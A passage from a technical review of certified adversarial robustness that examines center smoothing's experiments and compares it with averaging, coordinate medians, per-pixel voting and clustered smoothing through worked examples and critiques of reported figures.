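In this experiment, BigGAN turns 128 numbers, called latent variables, into a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels. The attacker tries to make the image visibly different by changing the latent variables slightly. Kumar and Goldstein compare images by LPIPS, the squared distance between network activations, and use Smooth-HD with its 30 candidate centres.

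They report that ε2 rises faster with ε1 than in the other experiments, and attribute this to the factor of ten. The smoothing error stays low, and the images from the smoothed generator look much like the originals. The approximation loosens the certificate more here than for boxes. With R̂ unchanged, exact balls would give 4R̂ instead of 10R̂, a reduction of 60%. The square-root argument for squared distances would give 9R̂ without changing the algorithm.

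The slack is printed as 0.8, but this is probably a misprint for 0.08. With a slack of 0.08 and ε1/σ = 1.5, about 280 of the 10,000 sampled distances could exceed R̂, far more than the four in the face-detector runs, so a few strange images would not have spoiled the certificate.

The certified perturbations are small. If the latent variables follow a standard normal distribution, as they usually do for such generators, a typical latent vector has length 11.3, and the largest ε1, 0.05, is less than half a percent of that. Kumar and Goldstein explain the small radii by the low dimension of the latent space. This is probably because the latent variables lack the redundancy of an image, where neighbouring pixels tend to be similar and a network can use that to average out noise.

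### Autoencoders and reconstructed images

Kumar and Goldstein also trained small autoencoders and reconstruction models on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The autoencoders compress an image to 256 numbers and then rebuild it. The reconstruction models start from 256 measurements, each a random weighted sum of the pixels. They use a fixed linear formula to turn the measurements into a rough image, then clean it up with a network like the autoencoder.

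In the reconstruction task, the attacker changes the measurements, not the image. How large a change an ε1 of 1 represents there depends on the size of the random weights, so the task can't be compared directly with one that measures ε1 in pixels, even at equal ε1.

For comparison with their total variation plots, Kumar and Goldstein give the largest possible distance as 1,458 for MNIST and 5,766 for CIFAR-10. These figures are half the true maximum. They are based on the assumption that neighbouring pixels of the difference between two images can differ by at most 1, but the difference ranges from −1 to 1, so neighbours can differ by 2. For example, the one-row images (0, 1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 1, 0) have the difference (−1, 1, −1, 1). A checkerboard and its negative reach the true maximum, which is 2,916 on MNIST and 11,532 on CIFAR-10.

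Neither maximum is a useful comparison, because real images are not checkerboards. But 1,458 is also the number of pairs of neighbouring pixels in the formula for an MNIST image, so dividing ε2 by it gives the average change in contrast between neighbours. For example, a certificate of 146 would allow an average change of 0.1, or about 26 brightness levels. It would not limit changes in overall brightness, which total variation does not measure.

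In the appendix, Kumar and Goldstein repeat these experiments with the angular distance, the angle between two images divided by 180 degrees, and find similar trends. They note that this distance lies between 0 and 1, but if all pixel values are non-negative, the angle cannot exceed 90 degrees, so a certificate of 0.5 or more guarantees nothing. Unlike total variation, the angular distance also ignores contrast, so the distance between an image and a copy with every pixel value halved is zero.

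### The comparison with averaging

Only the Euclidean experiments compare center smoothing with another certificate. The alternative method returns the average output over noisy copies of the input. To bound how far this average can move, Kumar and Goldstein use a result from earlier work by Wolf.

A short argument gives the same number for images. An attack of length 2σ can shift at most 68% of the probability from one set of outputs to another. Two images with k pixel values between 0 and 1 are at most √k apart, the distance from all black to all white. The average output therefore moves by at most 0.68√k, which is 19.04 for MNIST (k = 784) and 37.69 for CIFAR-10 (k = 3,072). Center smoothing's median certificates were lower at every ε1 in all four experiments.

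This baseline is easy to beat. A Euclidean distance of 19.04 between two MNIST images allows a root-mean-square change of 0.68 per pixel, or 173 of 255 brightness levels, so a digit could vanish without violating the bound. Staying below the baseline shows only that the certificates are not vacuous.

The bound is so loose because it is global, meaning it has to hold for every model and every input. *Center Smoothing for Certifiably Robust Vector-Valued Functions* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, illustrates this with a model that returns a black image if the first input coordinate is negative and the image of largest norm otherwise. If an attack moves that coordinate from −σ to σ, the share of largest-norm outputs rises from 16% to 84%, and the average output moves by 68% of the distance between the two images. No bound that holds for every model can be smaller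 than this.

Center smoothing's certificate is based on the outputs near one particular input. If the first coordinate is at −4σ, only about 3 in 100,000 noisy copies produce the bright image. Certify can leave those out, so R̂ and ε2 are both zero, while the global bound for MNIST is still 19. At −σ, R̂ has to include the bright images, so the certificate exceeds the largest possible distance and the global bound is better. The advantage of center smoothing thus depends on inputs lying away from such sudden changes, as the median test input apparently did.

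The global bound also depends only on the ratio ε1/σ, which these runs keep at 2, so it is the same for every ε1. Center smoothing's certificates grow with ε1, so their advantage may shrink or disappear for attacks stronger than those tested. A bound for the average computed from the outputs near each input would have been a more demanding comparison.

### The choice of noise

A higher ratio ε1/σ gave smaller certificates in all the experiments, even for the face detector, which used 10,000 certification samples. In the earlier model that returns one input coordinate, raising the ratio enlarged the certificate at that sample size. The scatter of the detector's boxes must therefore grow more than proportionally with the noise level σ. This is plausible because a detector may locate a face accurately under moderate noise but miss it entirely under heavier noise.

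Training also affects the size of the certificates. For the autoencoders and reconstruction models, Kumar and Goldstein added noise to the training images at the same level they later used for smoothing. Without this noise, both ε2 and the smoothing error under total variation got worse, though the certificates did not become trivial. Part of the robustness in the main plots therefore comes from the training, and a user who smooths an existing model without retraining it should expect larger certificates.

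Training with noise may also make a model less accurate on clean images. The smoothing error does not capture this loss because it compares the smoothed model with the base model after noisy training, not with the best model one could have trained without noise. If noisy training blurs every reconstruction, both models' outputs are blurred and the smoothing error stays small.

### Later work

All these certificates come from the inventors of center smoothing. Later papers on smoothing discuss the method, but that doesn't verify the original numbers. For instance, *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) lists center smoothing among earlier methods and contrasts its own guarantee with that of center smoothing. *Feature-Space Smoothing* bounds the cosine similarity between the smoothed representation of an input and the original clean representation, whereas center smoothing compares two smoothed outputs.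 The cosine bound therefore also covers the smoothing error, which center smoothing only measures.

*Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) addresses models that predict several possible outcomes, such as a car that may turn now or wait. Its main comparison is with α-smoothing, which discards extreme outputs and averages the rest, and so can predict a path between the two that no driver would take. If one outcome clearly dominates, center smoothing avoids this error by returning a centre near that outcome. But it would also drop the less likely outcome, and Figueiredo and colleagues argue that safety-critical applications have to take such outcomes into account.

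## Which methods avoid the enclosing ball, and what do they give up?

Averages, medians and votes can all replace the ball, and none of them needs an approximation factor β. In exchange, they accept fewer kinds of output, and most of them guarantee something other than a distance between whole outputs. They rely on the same Gaussian bound as center smoothing. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of certified networks, gives it in a form that covers the average of any quantity between 0 and 1, not just the probability of an event. The methods differ in the quantity they choose:

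| Method | Quantity it bounds | Guarantee | Outputs it accepts | Work besides running the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average output, rescaled to 0–1 | Range for each coordinate | Vectors with known limits | A running total |
| Coordinate medians | Probability that a coordinate is below a threshold | Range for each coordinate | Any vectors | Sorting each coordinate |
| Vote per pixel | Probability of a class at a pixel | Same class at each certified pixel | Labels in fixed positions | Counting labels |
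| Clustered trimmed means | Probability of landing in a region | Minimum probability of staying in certain regions | Vectors | Clustering and sorting |
| Center smoothing | Probability of landing in a ball | Distance of at most (1+β)R | Anything with a triangle inequality, even a relaxed one | About n²/2 distances |

### Averaging

Mean smoothing returns the average output over noisy copies. Suppose a coordinate always lies between known limits l and u, and write m for its average after rescaling to the range from 0 to 1. For every attack of length at most ε1, the average then stays between

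l + (u − l) · Φ(Φ⁻¹(m) − ε1/σ) and l + (u − l) · Φ(Φ⁻¹(m) + ε1/σ).

Chiang and colleagues derive this bound to show how loose it can be. Suppose the left edge of a box averages 320 in a photograph 640 pixels wide. With ε1/σ = 0.5, the bound allows the average to move between 197 and 443. For an edge that averages 32, the range is only 10 to 81, so the guarantee depends on where the object is in the picture.

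The bound uses only the average of the samples, so the range does not depend on how well they agree. If every noisy copy puts the edge at exactly 320, the range is 197 to 443. It is the same if the model outputs 0 on half of the copies and 640 on the other half, because the average is still 320.

For whole vectors, the short argument that reproduced Wolf's bound for images works in any norm. If no two outputs are more than D apart, the average moves by at most

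D · (2Φ(ε1/(2σ)) − 1),

which is about 20% of D at ε1/σ = 0.5. Without a limit on the outputs, outliers rule out any guarantee.

Averaging is still attractive because it needs no search and very little memory. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) builds on averaging for models that return a single number.

### Medians of each coordinate

Median smoothing sorts the sampled values of each coordinate and returns the middle one. Let q(p) be the value that a share p of the clean input's outputs do not exceed in that coordinate. Chiang and colleagues prove that, for every x′ within ε1,

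q(Φ(−ε1/σ)) ≤ median at x′ ≤ q(Φ(ε1/σ)).

With ε1/σ = 0.5, these are roughly the 31st and 69th percentiles. At x, the coordinate is below its 69th percentile on 69% of noisy copies. By the Gaussian bound, it is below that same value on at least half of the noisy copies at x′, so the median there cannot exceed it. The lower limit works the same way. Sorting is exact, so there is no β, and the outputs need not be bounded.

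Center smoothing can give a much looser bound than the percentiles do. For the model that returns the first coordinate of its input, an attack of length 2σ moves the median by exactly 2σ, and the bound from the percentiles is also 2σ. Center smoothing certifies 4.56σ with exact balls and 6.83σ with the factor-two rule, even when the distribution is known.

In the example of Gaussian outputs with 3,072 coordinates, each median can move by at most 0.5 when ε1/σ = 0.5. The whole image therefore moves by at most 0.5 × √3072, or about 28, compared with certificates of 112 for exact balls and 231 for the factor-two rule. Sampling error with 10,000 samples would raise this bound to roughly 35.

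Under ℓ∞, medians are never worse than center smoothing, apart from sampling error. If a ball of radius R holds a share Φ(ε1/σ) of the outputs, then in each coordinate at most a share Φ(−ε1/σ) lies below the ball and at most the same share above it. The Φ(−ε1/σ) and Φ(ε1/σ) percentiles are therefore both within R of the centre, so the median moves by at most 2R. This follows by direct calculation, not from a published theorem. Sorting thus achieves the guarantee of exact balls, even though approximating the ball within any factor below 2 is NP-hard under ℓ∞.

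Chiang and colleagues applied medians to object detectors. Taking medians requires the same box to be in the same position every time, but a detector returns a list of boxes whose length and order vary. They group the boxes by label and location, sort each group, and pad short lists with infinite values. They then find the worst overlap with the correct box by checking the 16 boxes formed from the lowest and highest values of the four coordinates. For example, if each edge of a 100-pixel square can move by 3 pixels, the overlap is at least 88%. Unlike center smoothing, this method certifies that a box is correct, not only that it is stable.

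On the 5,000 test photographs of MS-COCO, a standard detection benchmark, the unmodified YOLOv3 detector had an average precision of 48.7%. Smoothing reduced this to about 32%, and the precision guaranteed against attacks of length 0.36 was only about 4%. Without the step that removes noise from each copy before detection, the guaranteed precision fell to 0.4%. An actual attack on the smoothed detector lowered recall, the share of objects found, by only 1.1 percentage points. Chiang and colleagues conclude that the certificate is probably loose, though a stronger attack might have done more damage.

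These figures don't show that medians are worse than balls. The face-detector experiment with center smoothing had one box per photograph and measured only stability, whereas a COCO photograph can contain many objects that the detector must find and label correctly.

### The same samples, two certificates

Suppose a model that locates a landmark in the plane returns A = (0, 0) on 40% of noisy copies, B = (10, 0) on 30% and C = (0, 10) on 30%. The example uses ε1/σ = 0.5 and ignores slack and sampling error.

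Each coordinate is 0 on 70% of copies, so both of its percentiles are 0. The median is therefore A, and no attack of this size can move it, although A has only 40% of the outputs. The smallest half-enclosing ball contains A and either B or C. Its centre is halfway between them and its radius is 5, which gives a certificate of 10. If the ball must be centred on a sample, every possible centre needs radius 10, and the certificate is 30.

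Rotating the plane by 45 degrees moves B to (7.07, 7.07) and C to (−7.07, 7.07). The distances between the points stay the same, and so do both balls' certificates. The vertical coordinate is now 7.07 on 60% of copies, so the median is (0, 7.07), and an attack may lower the median's vertical coordinate to 0.

| Method | Output | Certificate | Output after rotation | Certificate after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
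| Coordinate medians | A | 0 | Midpoint of B and C | 7.07 |
| Exact ball | Midpoint of A and B, or of A and C | 10 | Unchanged | 10 |
| Factor-two rule | A, B or C | 30 | Unchanged | 30 |

The medians keep the smallest certificate, but after the rotation they return a point the model never output. Percentile smoothing takes each coordinate from a possible output of the base model, but the combined point may not be one. Chiang and colleagues' description of the method as always returning a possible output therefore holds only for each coordinate separately. The factor-two rule always returns an output the model produced.

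In Euclidean distance with d coordinates, the argument for ℓ∞ shows that the medians move by at most 2√d · R. In the plane this is 2.83R, so medians always do better there than the factor-two rule, which gives 3R. With more coordinates they can do worse. Suppose a model has 16 output coordinates and usually gets one of them wrong by 1. Each of the 32 possible errors occurs on 3% of copies, and the remaining 4% are correct. At ε1/σ = 2 the percentiles are 2.3% and 97.7%, so each coordinate's range is −1 to 1. The median bound must allow for all 16 coordinates moving by 1 at once, a distance of 4. A ball of radius 1 around the correct output contains every output, so the factor-two rule certifies a bound of 3. The median bound is larger because it uses each coordinate's range separately, which loses the information that only one coordinate goes wrong at a time.

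### A vote for every pixel

A segmentation model gives each pixel a class, such as road or pedestrian. Voting on the whole segmentation as a single label fails because the segmentations of two noisy copies of an image rarely agree on every pixel. Certifying each pixel separately and reporting the smallest radius also fails, because one unstable pixel can leave the whole image with little or no certified radius.

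Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, let the model abstain on unstable pixels. The user chooses a threshold τ of at least one half. A pixel receives a class only if that class has a probability above τ, and all such pixels share the radius

R = σΦ⁻¹(τ).

With σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, the radius R is 0.17. Raising the threshold τ increases R but causes more abstentions, mostly along the borders between objects.

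The guarantee is slightly weaker than their theorem states. A class's probability can fall from just above τ at x to just above one half at x′. It is still the most common class there, but it may no longer reach τ. An attacker therefore cannot change a certified pixel to another class, but may be able to make the model abstain on it.

Each pixel also requires a statistical test. If each of a million tests may fail with probability 0.001, about a thousand wrong certificates are possible. Kumar and Goldstein argue that this accumulating uncertainty makes guarantees difficult for large images. Dividing the permitted failure probability by the number of pixels solves the problem, and for stable pixels this correction requires few additional samples. If a pixel receives the same class on every copy, 25 copies are enough to show, with an error probability of 0.001, that its class has probability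 above 0.75. Reducing the error probability to 0.001 for a million pixels together takes 73 copies. The correction matters more for pixels just above the threshold, which need many more samples.

Fischer and colleagues report a certified pixel accuracy of up to 88% on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, and 55% on Pascal Context, whose images are more varied. Large areas such as road and sky dominate this measure. The mean intersection over union, which weights every class equally, was 0.6 on Cityscapes and 0.2 on Pascal Context.

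Majority votes on each pixel can also certify how much two masks overlap. Suppose a mask has 9,000 certified object pixels and 600 uncertain ones, and the rest are certified background. The masks chosen by majority vote at x and x′ both contain the 9,000 and differ at most in the 600, so their Jaccard distance is at most 600/9,600, or about 0.06. This gives a certificate without searching for an enclosing ball, which is NP-hard to find exactly for masks. Center smoothing may still do better when many pixels are uncertain but only a few change on any one noisy copy, for the same reason as in the example with 16 coordinates.

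Later work tries to reduce the abstentions. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) can assign an unstable pixel a broader class, such as "vehicle" instead of "bus". *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models* (2023) uses a diffusion model to remove the noise before segmentation.

### Predictions that must rotate with the input

The ball suits some tasks because their outputs have no natural axes. If we rotate a molecule, the forces on its atoms should rotate with it, and a model whose predictions do this is called equivariant. In *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023) prove that center smoothing preserves equivariance under any transformation that leaves output distances unchanged, provided the base model is equivariant and the noise has no preferred direction.

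This also holds for the factor-two rule, because a rotation preserves all pairwise distances, so the output with the smallest median distance is the same one, rotated. With fresh noise, two runs will not return exactly matching outputs, but the distribution of outputs rotates correctly. Averages also rotate correctly, but forces may have no known upper limit. Coordinate medians do not rotate correctly, as the landmark example showed.

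Equivariance extends the guarantee to attacks that also rotate the whole molecule. If a small change to the atoms' positions moves the predicted forces by at most ε2, the same bound holds with the rotation added, as long as one undoes the rotation before comparing the forces.

Schuchardt and colleagues tested this on eight sets of molecules, with σ = 1 femtometre and changes of up to 2 femtometres in the atoms' positions. The average certificates were 2 to 13 times smaller than the models' errors on test data, and the smoothed models never abstained. With 10,000 samples per batch, certifying one molecule for a thousand attack sizes took about 38 seconds.

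However, the certified changes of 2 femtometres are tiny compared with the distance between neighbouring atoms, about 100,000 femtometres, and far smaller than the atoms' ordinary thermal motion. The experiment shows that the method works with equivariant models, but not that the predictions withstand realistic measurement errors.

The appendix also explains how to use center smoothing, medians or votes with other kinds of noise by replacing the Gaussian bound with the bound for the new noise. This can cover, for example, attacks that alter only a patch of an image. The appendix also describes how to turn coordinate ranges into a distance. The box formed by the ranges has to lie inside the ball of the certified radius, but the appendix states this condition in reverse.

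### Models with several valid answers

Figueiredo and colleagues cluster the noisy outputs and smooth each cluster separately to preserve both of a car's options, turning and waiting. The smoothed model then picks a cluster at random, with probability proportional to its size, and returns that cluster's answer.

Within a cluster, α-smoothing takes a trimmed mean of each coordinate. α is the share of values discarded at each end, so 0 gives the mean and a value close to one half gives the median. Suppose there is one cluster of 30 samples, α is 0.2, and each sample lands in a given box with probability at least 0.9 after the attack. The trimmed mean is certain to lie in the box if at most six samples fall outside, which has a probability of at least 97%. Without trimming, all 30 would have to land inside, and the guaranteed probability of that is only 4%.

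In a driving simulator, Figueiredo and colleagues let a car go whenever the smoothed model predicted at least a 95% probability that an oncoming car would wait. Among 200 situations, both cars went in 2.5% with clustering, 7.5% with the plain mean and 16.5% with a trimmed mean without clusters. In simulated drone flights past obstacles, 10 of 100 crashed with clustering, 41 with the trimmed mean and 36 without smoothing. Figueiredo and colleagues do not compare their method with center smoothing.

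Their certificate is a minimum probability that the smoothed output lies in one of several boxes, so it contains no factor 1+β. It holds only if the model uses the same division into clusters at x and x′. Their algorithm builds the clusters from samples at x, but a deployed system that receives x′ has no access to x, so the guarantee might not apply unless the system uses a division fixed in advance. The bound can also weaken as the number of clusters grows.

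Other researchers have taken the opposite approach, protecting language models by discarding small clusters. Figueiredo and colleagues explain that adversarial examples often lie in small clusters next to the main one.

### Is there a best certificate?

These methods can't be ranked from their published results, which measure different things on different data. Chiang and colleagues report guaranteed precision, Fischer and colleagues report certified pixels, Figueiredo and colleagues report the probability of staying in a region, and *Feature-Space Smoothing* reports cosine similarity. These papers avoid center smoothing's factor β by certifying something else, and none of them proves a smaller β for center smoothing.

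Coordinate medians seem the natural first choice for boxes and other vectors, since they need no ball and can give much smaller certificates. For segmentation, voting also avoids the ball. Neither method works well for captions and transcripts. If one noisy copy produces "a dog on the grass" and another produces "dog on the grass", every shared word is in a different position, so a vote at each position would compare unrelated words. The two captions are only one word apart in edit distance, which center smoothing can use directly.
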